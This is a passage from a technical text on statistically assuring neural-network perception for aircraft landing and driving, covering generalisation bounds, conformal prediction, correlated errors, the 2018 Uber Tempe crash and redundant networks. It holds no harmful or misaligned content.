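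First, the estimates were biased in the validation data, mostly because of runways absent from the training data. Such a bias can last for a whole approach, in which case averaging over the images does not remove it.

Second, the largest errors, which are the ones that can cause an accident, departed most from the normal distribution. Under a normal distribution, an error of more than six standard deviations has a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁹. If one image in a thousand came from a harder group whose errors had three times the standard deviation, the same threshold would be only two standard deviations for that group, and nearly 5 percent of its errors would exceed it. The overall probability would rise to about 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, more than 20,000 times as high, although a plot of ordinary errors would look almost the same.

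The flight tests could not settle the matter. In March 2021 the system flew 18 approaches in Florida, some of them deliberately difficult. Guidance dropped out temporarily on two approaches during the first flight, and it was slightly wrong on the second flight because of an error in the runway database. Balduzzi and colleagues judged that the system had performed well and that they understood its failures. But if the approaches had been a random sample, two dropouts in 18 would be compatible with a dropout rate of up to 31 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

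### How a generalisation bound works

The simplest bound starts with a finished network and a fresh set of test images. Let R be its true error rate in service, which nobody knows. The testers draw n images independently from those it will meet in service, and find that it gets a share r of them wrong. On average r equals R, but in any one test it may be higher or lower by chance. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the two differ by more than a tolerance ε:

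P(|R − r| > ε) ≤ 2 × exp(−2nε²).

It holds for any network and any true error rate. The testers choose the largest probability δ they will accept of being misled by an unlucky sample, set the right-hand side equal to δ, and solve for the number of images:

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Pai applies this to the sign detector. The detector may miss the sign in at most 12.4 percent of images, and he asks for a miss rate of 10 percent in the test. He sets the tolerance at half the difference, 0.012, and δ at 10⁻³. The formula then gives

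n = ln(2,000) / (2 × 0.012²) = 7.6 / 0.000288, or 26,393 images after rounding up.

If the network misses no more than 10 percent of the test images, testers can be 99.9 percent confident that its true miss rate is below 11.2 percent. This bound is useful, and a test of that size is feasible.

Pai chose δ to match the order of magnitude of the safety target, but the target limits how often a system fails in service, while δ is the chance that the test gave a misleading result. If the result is misleading, the miss rate is too high on every aircraft that carries the network.

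The number of images rises quickly as the tolerance shrinks, because the formula divides by its square. The table compares it with the rule for failure-free tests, at the same confidence of 99.9 percent:

| Tolerance or limit | Images by Hoeffding's inequality | Images without any error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 26,393 | 573 |
| 10⁻³ | 3.8 million | 6,900 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 380 million | 69,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3.8 × 10¹² | 6.9 million |
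| 10⁻⁹ | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 6.9 billion |

At 95 percent confidence, the last figure in the right-hand column falls to the familiar 3 billion. The figure to its left is about a billion times larger, and a camera taking 30 images a second would need four billion years to record that many images.

Hoeffding's inequality requires so many images because it must also hold for a network that is wrong half the time, when test results vary most. It doesn't take into account that a good network rarely errs. The failure-free rule does, but a single error fails the test. Methods suited to the actual error rate fall between the two. Pai notes that his figure is pessimistic and that a normal approximation would need fewer images. For his example, it would need about 6,800.

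### Why the size of the network matters

Hoeffding's inequality applies only if the test images played no part in choosing the network. Suppose developers try 20 networks on the same images and keep the one with the lowest error rate. That measured rate is probably a little too low, because the network was chosen partly by luck. The standard correction, the union bound, adds up the probabilities that each of the 20 results is misleading. This replaces ln(2/δ) with ln(40/δ), and the number of images in Pai's example rises from 26,393 to about 36,800. The increase is modest because the number of candidates enters only through its logarithm.

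Training, however, chooses among vastly more candidates. A network with only one million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, can take 2 to the power of 32 million different forms. The logarithm of that number is about 22 million, so a guarantee based on the training images would need 77 billion of them for the same tolerance of 0.012. With 26,393 training images, the tolerance would be about 20, meaning that the true error rate would be at most 2,000 percentage points above the training error rate. Such a bound is called vacuous because it holds for every network, since no error rate exceeds 100 percent.

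(Pai suggests using his formula to determine the size of the training set as well as the test set. It works only for the test set, because it treats the network as fixed in advance.)

A network can be good even if its bound is vacuous. The bound has to hold for the worst network that could have fitted the training data, even one that memorised every image. In practice training tends to find much better networks, but the bound doesn't reflect that.

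PAC-Bayes bounds are an attempt to do so. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that the result is close to the truth with high probability. Before looking at the data, developers choose a probability distribution P over possible networks. Training then leads to a second distribution Q, concentrated on networks that do well. One version of the bound is

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n)],

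where r(Q) is the average error rate on the training images of networks drawn from Q, R(Q) is their average true error rate, and KL(Q‖P) measures how far training has moved the distribution. A large network gets a good bound if training has moved it only a little.

Suppose KL is 5,000, there are 100,000 training images, and δ is again 10⁻³. The square root is then about 0.16. The bound is no longer vacuous, but a network with no training errors could still be wrong on one image in six. A sharper bound for networks without training errors would need about five trillion images to reach 10⁻⁹.

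PAC-Bayes bounds also require developers to choose P without using the training data, and the images must be independent. The guarantee covers the average performance of many networks drawn at random from Q, but an aircraft normally carries one fixed network.

Balduzzi and colleagues distinguish bounds based on a network's complexity from bounds based on its performance on separate data. The second type needs few assumptions about the network but a lot of data, and it doesn't explain why the network generalises. Safety approval depends more on how strong the guarantee is than on that explanation, so a separate test set is usually the better choice.

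### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction limits the error of each answer instead of the average error rate. To apply it to the landing system, engineers could set aside 999 approaches not used in training and record the largest position error on each. If the next approach comes from the same source, its largest error is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so the chance that it exceeds all the earlier ones is at most one in 1,000. The engineers can therefore add a margin equal to the largest of the 999 recorded errors to every position estimate, and the margin will cover the error on at least 99.9 percent of approaches. They don't need to know anything about the network or the shape of the error distribution.

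More refined versions widen the margin when the network's uncertainty estimate is higher. A system could then abandon the landing if the margin became too wide. Pai mentions research that uses conformal prediction to derive lower bounds on the reliability of neural networks.

The approaches must be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. This is weaker than independence, but it still rules out a gradual change in weather or equipment. The amount of data required is again the problem. After 999 approaches, the probability that the next error exceeds the largest one observed is at most one in 1,000. Lowering that bound to 10⁻⁹ would take 999,999,999 approaches.

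The guarantee is also an average over all approaches, so it doesn't assure a crew that the margin is large enough in the conditions they are flying in. If some rare kind of fog occurs on fewer than one approach in 1,000, the margin could be too small on every approach in that fog and still be large enough 99.9 percent of the time overall.

### When 30,000 images count as 200

All these methods assume the data are independent, or at least exchangeable, but test images from a landing camera come in long sequences. Suppose testers record 100 approaches with 300 images each (ten seconds of video at 30 images a second). That gives them 30,000 images, apparently more than Pai's example requires.

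To find out how much these images are worth, let ρ be the correlation between the errors on any two images of the same approach, and m the number of images per approach. The random variation in the measured error rate is then larger than for independent images. Its variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, because each image shares part of its error with the m − 1 others. Dividing the number of images by this factor gives the effective sample size. For a correlation of 0.5,

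30,000 / (1 + 299 × 0.5) = 30,000 / 150.5 ≈ 200.

The 30,000 images carry about as much information on the average error rate as 200 independent ones. Recording more images on each approach would hardly help, since an approach can never be worth more than 1/ρ images, or two in this case. The next table shows how the result depends on the correlation:

| Correlation within an approach | Effective size of 30,000 images | Approaches needed for 26,393 effective images |
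|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 88 |
| 0.01 | 7,500 | 350 |
| 0.1 | 970 | 2,700 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 13,200 |
| 1 | 100 | 26,393 |

Hoeffding's inequality requires independent observations, so using the effective sample size in it isn't strictly valid. Testers can instead treat each approach as a single observation, the share of its images that the network gets wrong. If the approaches are independent, the inequality is then valid with n = 100, and its tolerance at 99.9 percent confidence is 0.195. A network that misses the runway in 10 percent of the test images might therefore have a true miss rate of nearly 30 percent. Wrongly treating all 30,000 images as independent would put the upper limit at about 11 percent.

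Even the approaches may not be independent. Balduzzi and colleagues found a bias on unfamiliar runways, and such a bias would affect every landing on the same runway. A hundred approaches to five runways may therefore be weak evidence of how the system will perform on a sixth.

### Test images must represent operation

The second condition is that the test images come from the same distribution as the images in service. According to Balduzzi and colleagues, this means that the data must cover all the situations in which the system will operate, and that each situation must appear about as often as it does in practice.

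Balduzzi and colleagues checked the first requirement for the aircraft's position by dividing the range of each of three measurements into ten intervals, which gives 1,000 boxes. About 700 of these contained at least one image from the training or validation data. Most of the empty boxes represented dangerous positions that test pilots have good reason to avoid, such as a steep approach far to one side of the runway. The data also lacked runways wider than 50 metres and desert surroundings, and contained too little bad weather. The researchers concluded that their data were not complete enough, as they had expected for a project of this size.

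Even full coverage would not establish the error rate in each box, because a single image is not enough to measure it. The number of boxes also multiplies with every added condition, and six measurements instead of three would produce a million. Developers can fill gaps with altered or simulated images, but then they must show that the network behaves the same on these as on real ones.

Rare conditions cause a different problem from changed conditions. Suppose smoke from a field fire hides part of the runway on one approach in 100,000, and the system always fails then. A random sample of 10,000 approaches has a 90 percent chance of containing no smoke. The bounds remain valid because their tolerance is much larger than the 10⁻⁵ that smoke adds to the failure probability. But that 10⁻⁵ alone is 10,000 times a target of 10⁻⁹ per approach.

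If the distribution itself changes, the bounds no longer apply to the system in service. This is called distribution shift. The possible damage depends on how different the two distributions are. If d is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to any set of images, then

error rate in service ≤ error rate under test conditions + d.

For example, if one approach in 100 happens in conditions absent from the test data, d is at least 0.01 and the error rate may be a percentage point higher than the test implies. To support a rate of 10⁻⁹ in this way, engineers would have to know the distribution of images in service to within one part in a billion, and no airport keeps records that would allow this.

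Pai addresses gradual change by describing the operational design domain carefully and considering how long the input distribution is likely to remain stable. Restricting the landing system to daylight and good visibility also helps. The function that checks for unfamiliar images can catch some of the remaining cases but will miss others.

The network can also change after training, because developers usually train it on one kind of computer and then convert it to run on the aircraft's hardware. Cima and colleagues consider it a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold after this conversion. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore plan to run the test images through the network before and after it.

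### Searching for failures in a simulator

Since random testing wastes most of its effort on easy cases, engineers can look for failures where they are likely and correct for this afterwards. The technique is called importance sampling. Suppose that a runway detector fails on 10 percent of approaches in a condition that occurs once in 10,000 approaches, and never fails otherwise. Its failure probability is 10⁻⁵, and testers would need about three million random approaches to see 30 failures. In a simulator they can choose the difficult condition half the time, and 600 approaches then produce about 30 failures. Because the condition appears 5,000 times as often as in service, each failure counts for only 1/5,000. The estimate is again

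30 / 600 / 5,000 = 10⁻⁵.

This works only if the testers already know which condition is difficult. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) developed a method that identifies the difficult conditions during the test. They simulated approaches with different glide slope angles and distances to the runway, gave the images to a neural network, and recorded whether it detected the runway. A statistical model, called a surrogate, then predicted the results for untried combinations of angle and distance.

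The method next simulates combinations where the surrogate is most uncertain, combinations on the predicted border between success and failure, and combinations where failure seems likely. In each case it accounts for how often the combinations would occur in service. Since the surrogate is much faster than the simulator, the method can then use it to evaluate many combinations and estimate the overall failure probability. Moss and colleagues report that this gives more accurate estimates than existing methods, with orders of magnitude fewer simulations. They were already using the method to support FAA approval of an autonomous cargo aircraft.

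The savings are real, and a list of the conditions in which a network fails is useful to its developers even without a probability. But the two variables describe only a small part of how landing images differ. If the simulator never produces a wet runway in low sun, the estimate leaves out any failures that condition would cause. The estimate also depends on the assumed frequencies. If a difficult condition is ten times as common as the testers believe, its contribution to the estimated failure probability will be a tenth of what it should be.

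A surrogate can also miss small, isolated failure regions between the tested combinations, and a neural network may have more of these regions than Bishop's reactor programs did. The runway-detector experiment counts missed runways in single images, so engineers would still have to convert the result into a failure probability per approach.

### Statistical certificates

Regulators have not settled on a method for using any of this evidence to grant approval. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the Austrian inspection company TÜV Austria and its partners, describes practical certification schemes as still scarce.

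*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a two-stage scheme modeled on aviation. A public authority first decides what failure probability is acceptable and for which range of inputs. A statistical test then determines whether the system meets that limit, without access to its parameters. This division sensibly separates the political decision about acceptable risk from the technical task of measuring the system's risk.

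The test makes many small random changes to an image and records the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer each time. If these values follow a normal distribution, either directly or after a mathematical transformation, the test uses that distribution to calculate how often a random change would make the network fail. It repeats this for a random set of images that the network classifies correctly, averages the results, and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

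Levy and Perl cite a comparison of statistical estimates with exact calculations on small collision-avoidance networks of 300 neurons. The estimates were within 1 percent of the exact failure probabilities and took less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. Levy and Perl also present an automatic braking system as a proof of concept that the procedure can handle a network of practical size.

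Levy and Perl describe the result as an upper bound on the system's true failure rate, which overstates it. The test measures how easily small changes to an input turn a correct answer into a wrong one. It excludes images the network already gets wrong, so a network could pass even if it never recognises a pedestrian in a wheelchair. Another weakness is that the test relies on a normal distribution to predict failures too rare to appear in the sample. They acknowledge that the assumption of normality doesn't always hold, and the landing system's errors departed from it mainly at the extremes.

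The margin also limits what the scheme can certify. With 10,000 independent images and 99.9 percent confidence, Hoeffding's inequality adds about two percentage points to the estimated failure rate. An authority could use such a test to enforce a limit of one failure in 20, but even a perfect score would not show that the failure rate is at most one in 1,000.

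## The Tempe crash of 2018: many observations and no correct track

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Herzberg, 49, was the first pedestrian recorded as killed in a collision with a self-driving car. The car was a Volvo SUV to which Uber had added its own sensors and driving software. An operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency.

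The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the collision from the car's data. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and followed her until the collision. But it never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted that she would cross in front of the car. Because the software did detect her, a test that only counted detections in single images might not have revealed a problem.

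### The last six seconds

Herzberg was walking from the median towards the right-hand side of the road, about 120 metres from the nearest crosswalk. It was dark, but the road was dry and had street lighting. The car approached in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph (71 km/h), just below the speed limit. The table shows how the software classified her and the path it predicted for her. The first detection came from radar and the later classifications from lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses.

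| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | vehicle | along the left lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | vehicle and other, alternating | along the left lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | bicycle | along the left lane |
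| 1.5 | 43.8 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around an object it had classified as stationary. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency. It then withheld braking for one second, as its designers intended. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h), and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had slowed slightly before the impact only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

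### How a tracker combines detections

Sensors deliver new detections many times a second, each slightly wrong and none marked with the object it came from. A tracker is a program that turns them into a list of objects with positions and velocities. It begins with association, predicting where each known object should be by now and matching new detections to those predictions. Next comes filtering, which combines the predicted position with the measured one. The most common method, the Kalman filter, calculates in one dimension

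new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction), with K = P / (P + R),

where P is the variance of the prediction's error and R that of the measurement's. If the prediction is uncertain by 0.1 metres and the measurement by 0.3, K is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.09) = 0.1, and the estimate moves a tenth of the way towards the measurement. A single bad measurement therefore does little damage.

The tracker also has to determine which detections correspond to real objects. It might confirm a new object after three detections in five images, and delete one after several images in a row without a detection.

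An object's history is especially useful for calculating its sideways velocity, which can't be determined from a single position. Judging by the road widths in the NTSB's account, Herzberg walked about 9.5 metres in the 5.6 seconds, or 1.7 metres per second. Suppose a sensor measures her sideways position ten times a second, with an independent error of 0.3 metres each time. A velocity calculated from two successive measurements is uncertain by 4.2 metres per second, too much to distinguish a walking person from a lamp post. Fitting a straight line to one second of measurements reduces the uncertainty to 0.3 metres per second, which is small enough to show that she is crossing.

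Uber's software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from an assumed goal, which depended on its class. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions and relied only on the current position and the goal, if there was one. It expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. An object classed as "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

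### Why 56 observations did not give 56 chances

The timeline appears to use data points a tenth of a second apart, which makes about 56 between the first detection and the impact. With an independent 90 percent chance of misclassifying Herzberg at each point, the software would have got all 56 wrong only 0.3 percent of the time. With a 50 percent chance, the probability of getting all 56 wrong would be about 10⁻¹⁷.

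These numbers don't measure how strongly the real errors were correlated. Investigators studied this encounter because it ended in a death, and even very unlikely sequences eventually occur given enough encounters. But there is little reason to expect independent errors when the sensors keep observing the same person with the same bicycle in the same light. The NTSB attributes the failure to the absence of a crosswalk, because the design made no allowance for jaywalking. That explains the wrong predicted path better than the wrong classification, because the software could classify people as pedestrians away from crosswalks.

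The software's classifications of the pedestrian varied, but a tracker could not have fixed the error by smoothing them out, because none of the three classes she received led to the right prediction. The software predicted that she would travel along the left lane when it classified her as a vehicle or a bicycle, and that she would stay where she was when it classified her as an unknown object. It could have predicted from her velocity that she would cross, but only if it had classified her as a pedestrian for long enough. More observations with the same three classes would have given it no new reason to brake until she reached the car's lane.

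Discarding her history explains only part of the failure. The software classified her as a bicycle without interruption from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact. She moved nearly two metres sideways in that time, but the software kept predicting a path along the left lane. It seems to have given more weight to the goal it assumed she had than to her actual movement.

A simpler tracker might have done better without classifying her. By 4.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 80 metres away, lidar had tracked her for a second. Extending her movement in a straight line would have placed her in the car's lane as the car arrived. The car could have stopped in a little over 40 metres, even within the software's limits on braking.

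### The other safeguards

Better tracking might have prevented the crash, but so might several safeguards unrelated to tracking. Uber had introduced the one-second delay, which it called action suppression, because false alarms could cause needless violent manoeuvres. During that second, the software checked the hazard and searched for another path. The operator could also take over, but no alarm sounded to prompt her. If braking within the set limits could no longer prevent a collision after the delay, the software did not brake hard even to soften the impact.

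The delay alone probably made little difference to the impact speed. With 1.2 seconds left, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg. The software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared, and it also limited how quickly braking could increase, so reaching that maximum would take 1.4 seconds. Braking immediately within both limits would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 to roughly 35 mph.

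Uber's system switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, a separate safeguard, during automated driving because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not resolve conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, so the true result might have been worse, but a British test centre that re-enacted the crash with a dummy also found that the car either stopped in time or slowed significantly. These results are evidence about the lack of a second safeguard, not about the main system's errors over time.

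The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. Her inattention, much like a network's errors, tended to persist from one second to the next. She looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. If each second had been independent, she would have looked down throughout only about 0.5 percent of five-second stretches. But her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds, and she looked down for five seconds before the crash.

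Poor safety management was behind all this. Uber's self-driving division had no formal safety plan and no manager responsible only for safety. A few months earlier, it had cut the crew from two operators to one, and it rarely checked the videos that would have revealed phone use. Its operators regularly encountered jaywalkers, and their training covered jaywalking, yet the software assigned no goal to a person crossing away from a crosswalk. The NTSB also listed Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs as contributing factors.

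The crash is therefore weak evidence against learned components themselves. Engineers designed the rules that discarded an object's history and assigned its goal, and could find and correct them like mistakes in any other program. Only the repeated misclassification resembles the sign detector's correlated errors, and we cannot tell from one crash how often such misclassification occurs.

### What Uber changed

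Uber suspended testing after the crash and resumed it in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Its software now kept an object's earlier positions when the classification changed, and it could assign pedestrians the goal of crossing anywhere. It also braked without the one-second delay, even when braking could only make a collision less severe. Engineers quadrupled the rate at which braking could build up. By the same rough calculation as before, this would have reduced the impact speed in Tempe to about 23 mph, even if the software had recognised the danger just as late.

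After the crash, Uber moved its own radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. Two people rode in each car, and a camera system sounded a chime if the one in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

Uber replayed the crash data through software from September 2018. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said the new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than four seconds before it. The new version contained other changes too, so the result doesn't show which changes mattered. It also doesn't show how the software would handle another unusual pedestrian, since the developers already knew this case.

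### Lasting misses and unstable classifications in recent systems

Newer perception software still makes errors that last for many images. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) compared the output of such software with the known positions of objects in recordings of real traffic. One detector, BEVFusion, missed a car almost directly ahead for about 16 seconds, or around 160 labelled images in a row at ten images a second. Even if a detector missed the car in 90 percent of images, with each miss independent of the others, it would miss all 160 in only about one in 20 million such sequences. A tracker called AB3DMOT spent 19 seconds following a car that did not exist. Requiring several detections before confirming an object offers little protection against a false detection that keeps returning.

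Kaul and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't indicate how common such errors are. Between 65 and 93 percent of the errors in their evaluation fell below their thresholds for a critical error. The missed car would have required only moderate braking, at most 2.4 metres per second squared. The software was not driving, so nobody can tell how a complete system would have reacted.

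Perception errors can persist because the conditions that cause them persist. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) trained a runtime monitor to learn the conditions in which perception software becomes unreliable, such as weather, time of day and image contrast. As with the sign detector, these conditions often barely change within a few seconds.

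Even a short gap in detection can be dangerous if the system discards its earlier observations. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) describes simulated motorway driving in which the software stopped detecting the car ahead for more than 0.4 seconds. When the car reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object. Braking began 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27 percent of the runs ended in a collision.

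*COVTrack++* (2026) reports that the confidence scores of some objects rise and fall even when the objects look almost the same in neighbouring images, which makes detections flicker and tracks break up. In *Rethinking Temporal Consistency in Video Object-Centric Learning* (2026), a model outlined objects well in every image but mixed up which was which from one image to the next, a related fault that tests on single images can miss.

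Linking detections over time does help. *Multi-Object Tracking Consistently Improves Wildlife Inference* (2026) added a tracker to a classifier that had briefly labelled a rabbit as a swan and a cat. The labels became steadier, and the best trackers raised the accuracy score by up to 5 percent on one collection of videos and by 2 or 3 percent on two others. If the classifier's errors were independent from frame to frame, the gains would probably have been larger, unless it was already close to perfect.

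Another remedy is to take a majority vote over the labels from recent images, which *BMCTrack-d* (2026) does to identify pigs by the marks on their backs. This works as long as most of the recent labels are correct. In Tempe, a vote might have kept the classification stable and so preserved Herzberg's tracking history, but it could not have produced the label "pedestrian", which the software never gave her. A stable label of "vehicle" or "bicycle" would probably still have put her predicted path in the left lane.

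## Redundant networks: do separately trained models fail independently?

Further observations of Elaine Herzberg added little evidence for braking, because the same Uber software interpreted all of them. Engineers can instead add a second, separately trained network, hoping it will be right when the first is wrong.

In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) tested whether small image classifiers fail independently. Even when they made two networks as different as they could, the correlation between the networks' errors was close to 0.6. With that correlation, two networks that each fail on one input in a thousand would fail together on about six inputs in 10,000. This is not much better than a single network, and it is 600 times the one in a million expected if their failures were independent.

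### The joint failure probability

Suppose two channels each fail with probability p. For each input, let F₁ be 1 if the first channel fails and 0 if it works, and define F₂ in the same way for the second. The product F₁F₂ is 1 only when both fail, so its average is the joint failure probability. Under independence this average would be p². The correlation ρ is the excess over p², divided by the variance of one channel's failures, which is p(1 − p):

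ρ = (P(both fail) − p²) / (p(1 − p)).

Solving for the joint failure probability gives

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

For p = 10⁻³ and ρ = 0.6, this is 10⁻⁶ + 0.6 × 10⁻³ × 0.999, or about 6 × 10⁻⁴, nearly all of which comes from the second term.

Dividing the formula by p gives the probability that the second network fails when the first has failed, p + ρ(1 − p). When p is small, this is approximately ρ, the correlation. With a correlation of 0.6, the second network also fails on about 60 percent of the inputs on which the first fails. To get most of the benefit of independence, the correlation has to be about as small as p, which is one in a thousand here.

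### How much testing independent channels would save

A direct test of a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ takes three billion demands without a failure. If two independent channels share the work, each may fail with a probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, the square root of the target. Either channel's test could give a misleading result, so testers who want 95 percent confidence overall need 97.5 percent for each channel, and the rule of 3/p becomes 3.7/p. In general, Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that each of n independent channels needs

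ln(n/δ) / (target)^(1/n)

failure-free demands, where δ is the accepted chance of a misleading result. For two channels that makes about 117,000 each, or 233,000 in all, nearly 13,000 times fewer than the direct test. In their most favourable case for driverless cars, a second independent channel reduces the test data by a factor of almost 29,000.

The saving shrinks as soon as the channels are correlated, because each channel must then be far more reliable to meet the same target:

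| Correlation | Failure probability allowed per channel | Failure-free demands, both channels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 233,000 |
| 0.001 | 10⁻⁶ | 7.4 million |
| 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ | 74 million |
| 0.1 | 10⁻⁸ | 740 million |
| 0.6 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.4 billion |

In the last row, testing the two channels separately takes more demands than testing the complete system. Even a correlation of 0.01, which Gottschalk and colleagues describe as rare in nature, eliminates more than 99 percent of the saving.

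Testers would also have to show that the correlation is as low as they claim. To keep the advantage of squaring, it must be below roughly 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. If the true correlation is zero, the measured value still varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1/√N after N demands. Showing with 95 percent confidence that it lies below the limit therefore takes about

(1.645 / (3.2 × 10⁻⁵))² ≈ 2.7 billion demands,

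which is hardly less than the direct test. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, had come to a similar conclusion about conventional programs. They argue that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at such low failure rates, and that the informal arguments for it are too weak to make it an axiom.

### Pairs of image classifiers

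Gottschalk and colleagues used two public image collections, EMNIST (handwritten letters) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles). They trained simple networks in pairs and varied whether the two networks learned from the same images, had the same architecture, and got their random starting values from the same method. They trained each of the eight combinations ten times.

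The table shows the two extremes. The last two columns follow from the formula for joint failure.

| Images | The two networks | Correlation | Average accuracy | Both wrong | Both wrong if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | alike in all three | 0.71 | 91.2% | 6.5% | 0.8% |
| Letters | different in all three | 0.58 | 89.6% | 6.5% | 1.1% |
| Photographs | alike in all three | 0.73 | 72.3% | 22% | 8% |
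| Photographs | different in all three | 0.65 | 66.3% | 26% | 11% |

Changing the architecture or the starting values barely affected the correlation. Using separate training images reduced it but also made the networks less accurate, which is puzzling because every network was supposed to have the same number of training images. For letters, the two effects cancelled out, and the pair was wrong together as often as before. For photographs, the pair trained on separate images was wrong together more often, so a designer who looked only at the correlation would have chosen the worse pair.

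They then sorted the test images into eight equal groups by how uncertain the two networks were. Among the images where both networks were most confident, the correlation was close to 1. Among the least certain images it fell to about 0.25, which was still statistically incompatible with independence. So the networks shared nearly all of their confident mistakes, which a system can't catch by checking for low confidence. Some of these mistakes may be due to ambiguous images rather than flaws in the networks. A handwritten capital I and a small l can be the same vertical stroke, and no amount of training will let a network tell them apart.

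These networks are wrong far more often than any an engineer would put in a vehicle, but *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (Doran and Reif, 2020) gives some evidence that the correlation is no lower for more accurate ones. Three of the networks it tested on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, had the same convolutional architecture, the usual kind for images, and differed in how many bits they used for their internal numbers. Each was wrong on 0.4 to 0.5 percent of the images. Any two of them gave the same wrong answer on 0.21 to 0.25 percent, compared with at most about 0.002 percent if their errors were independent. The correlations between their errors were therefore at least 0.46 to 0.59.

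A fully connected network, which has a simpler architecture, shared fewer errors with the convolutional networks but was about four times as likely to be wrong.

Separate training data has a drawback here too. When Doran and Reif divided the 60,000 training images between two networks and added their outputs, the pair got 99.57 percent of the digits right, compared with 99.58 percent for one network trained on all the images.

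### Training networks to make different mistakes

If diversity doesn't arise by itself, developers can try to train for it. Gottschalk and colleagues added a penalty to the training objective. Whenever one network gave a wrong answer, the penalty grew with the probability the other network assigned to the same answer. A weight set how much the penalty counted relative to ordinary accuracy.

For two networks reading letters, a moderate penalty weight reduced the correlation to about 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point, from about 93.5 percent. The largest weight brought the correlation below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy dropped from 91 to roughly 72 percent. Another penalty, aimed directly at the correlation, made it negative but improved the pair's combined accuracy less. Low correlation is of little use when it comes from one network failing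 on images that are easy for the other.

They also trained committees of five networks. The next table gives the share of images on which at least a given number of the five were right, without any penalty. In the first committee, all five networks read the same image of a letter. In the second, each network saw a three-dimensional model of a digit from its own fixed angle, as a toy version of five different sensors.

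| Networks right | Letters, measured | Letters, if independent | Five views, measured | Five views, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 96% | 99.999% | 97% | 99.9% |
| At least 2 | 94% | 99.97% | 92% | 98% |
| At least 3 | 92% | 99.4% | 82% | 90% |
| At least 4 | 90% | 93% | 65% | 63% |
| All 5 | 85% | 62% | 39% | 24% |

(The independent figures for letters come from the binomial formula with an accuracy of 91 percent. Gottschalk and colleagues print lower ones in all rows but the first, which don't fit the accuracy they report.)

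At least three of the five letter-reading networks were right on 92 percent of images, barely more often than a single network. All five were wrong on about 4 percent, several thousand times the rate expected if they failed independently. The last row shows the opposite pattern because correlated networks are also right together more often.

With the five views, the networks' errors had an average correlation of only 0.24, and adding up the five outputs gave an accuracy of 89 percent, compared with 82 percent for the best single network. For letters, adding up the outputs gained about one percentage point. But the individual networks were poor, partly because a single view of a small three-dimensional model hides much of its shape, and Gottschalk and colleagues warn that the result doesn't apply directly to real sensors such as cameras and radar. Even with the lowest correlation they measured,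 they expect redundancy to reduce the test data needed by at most a factor of ten.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

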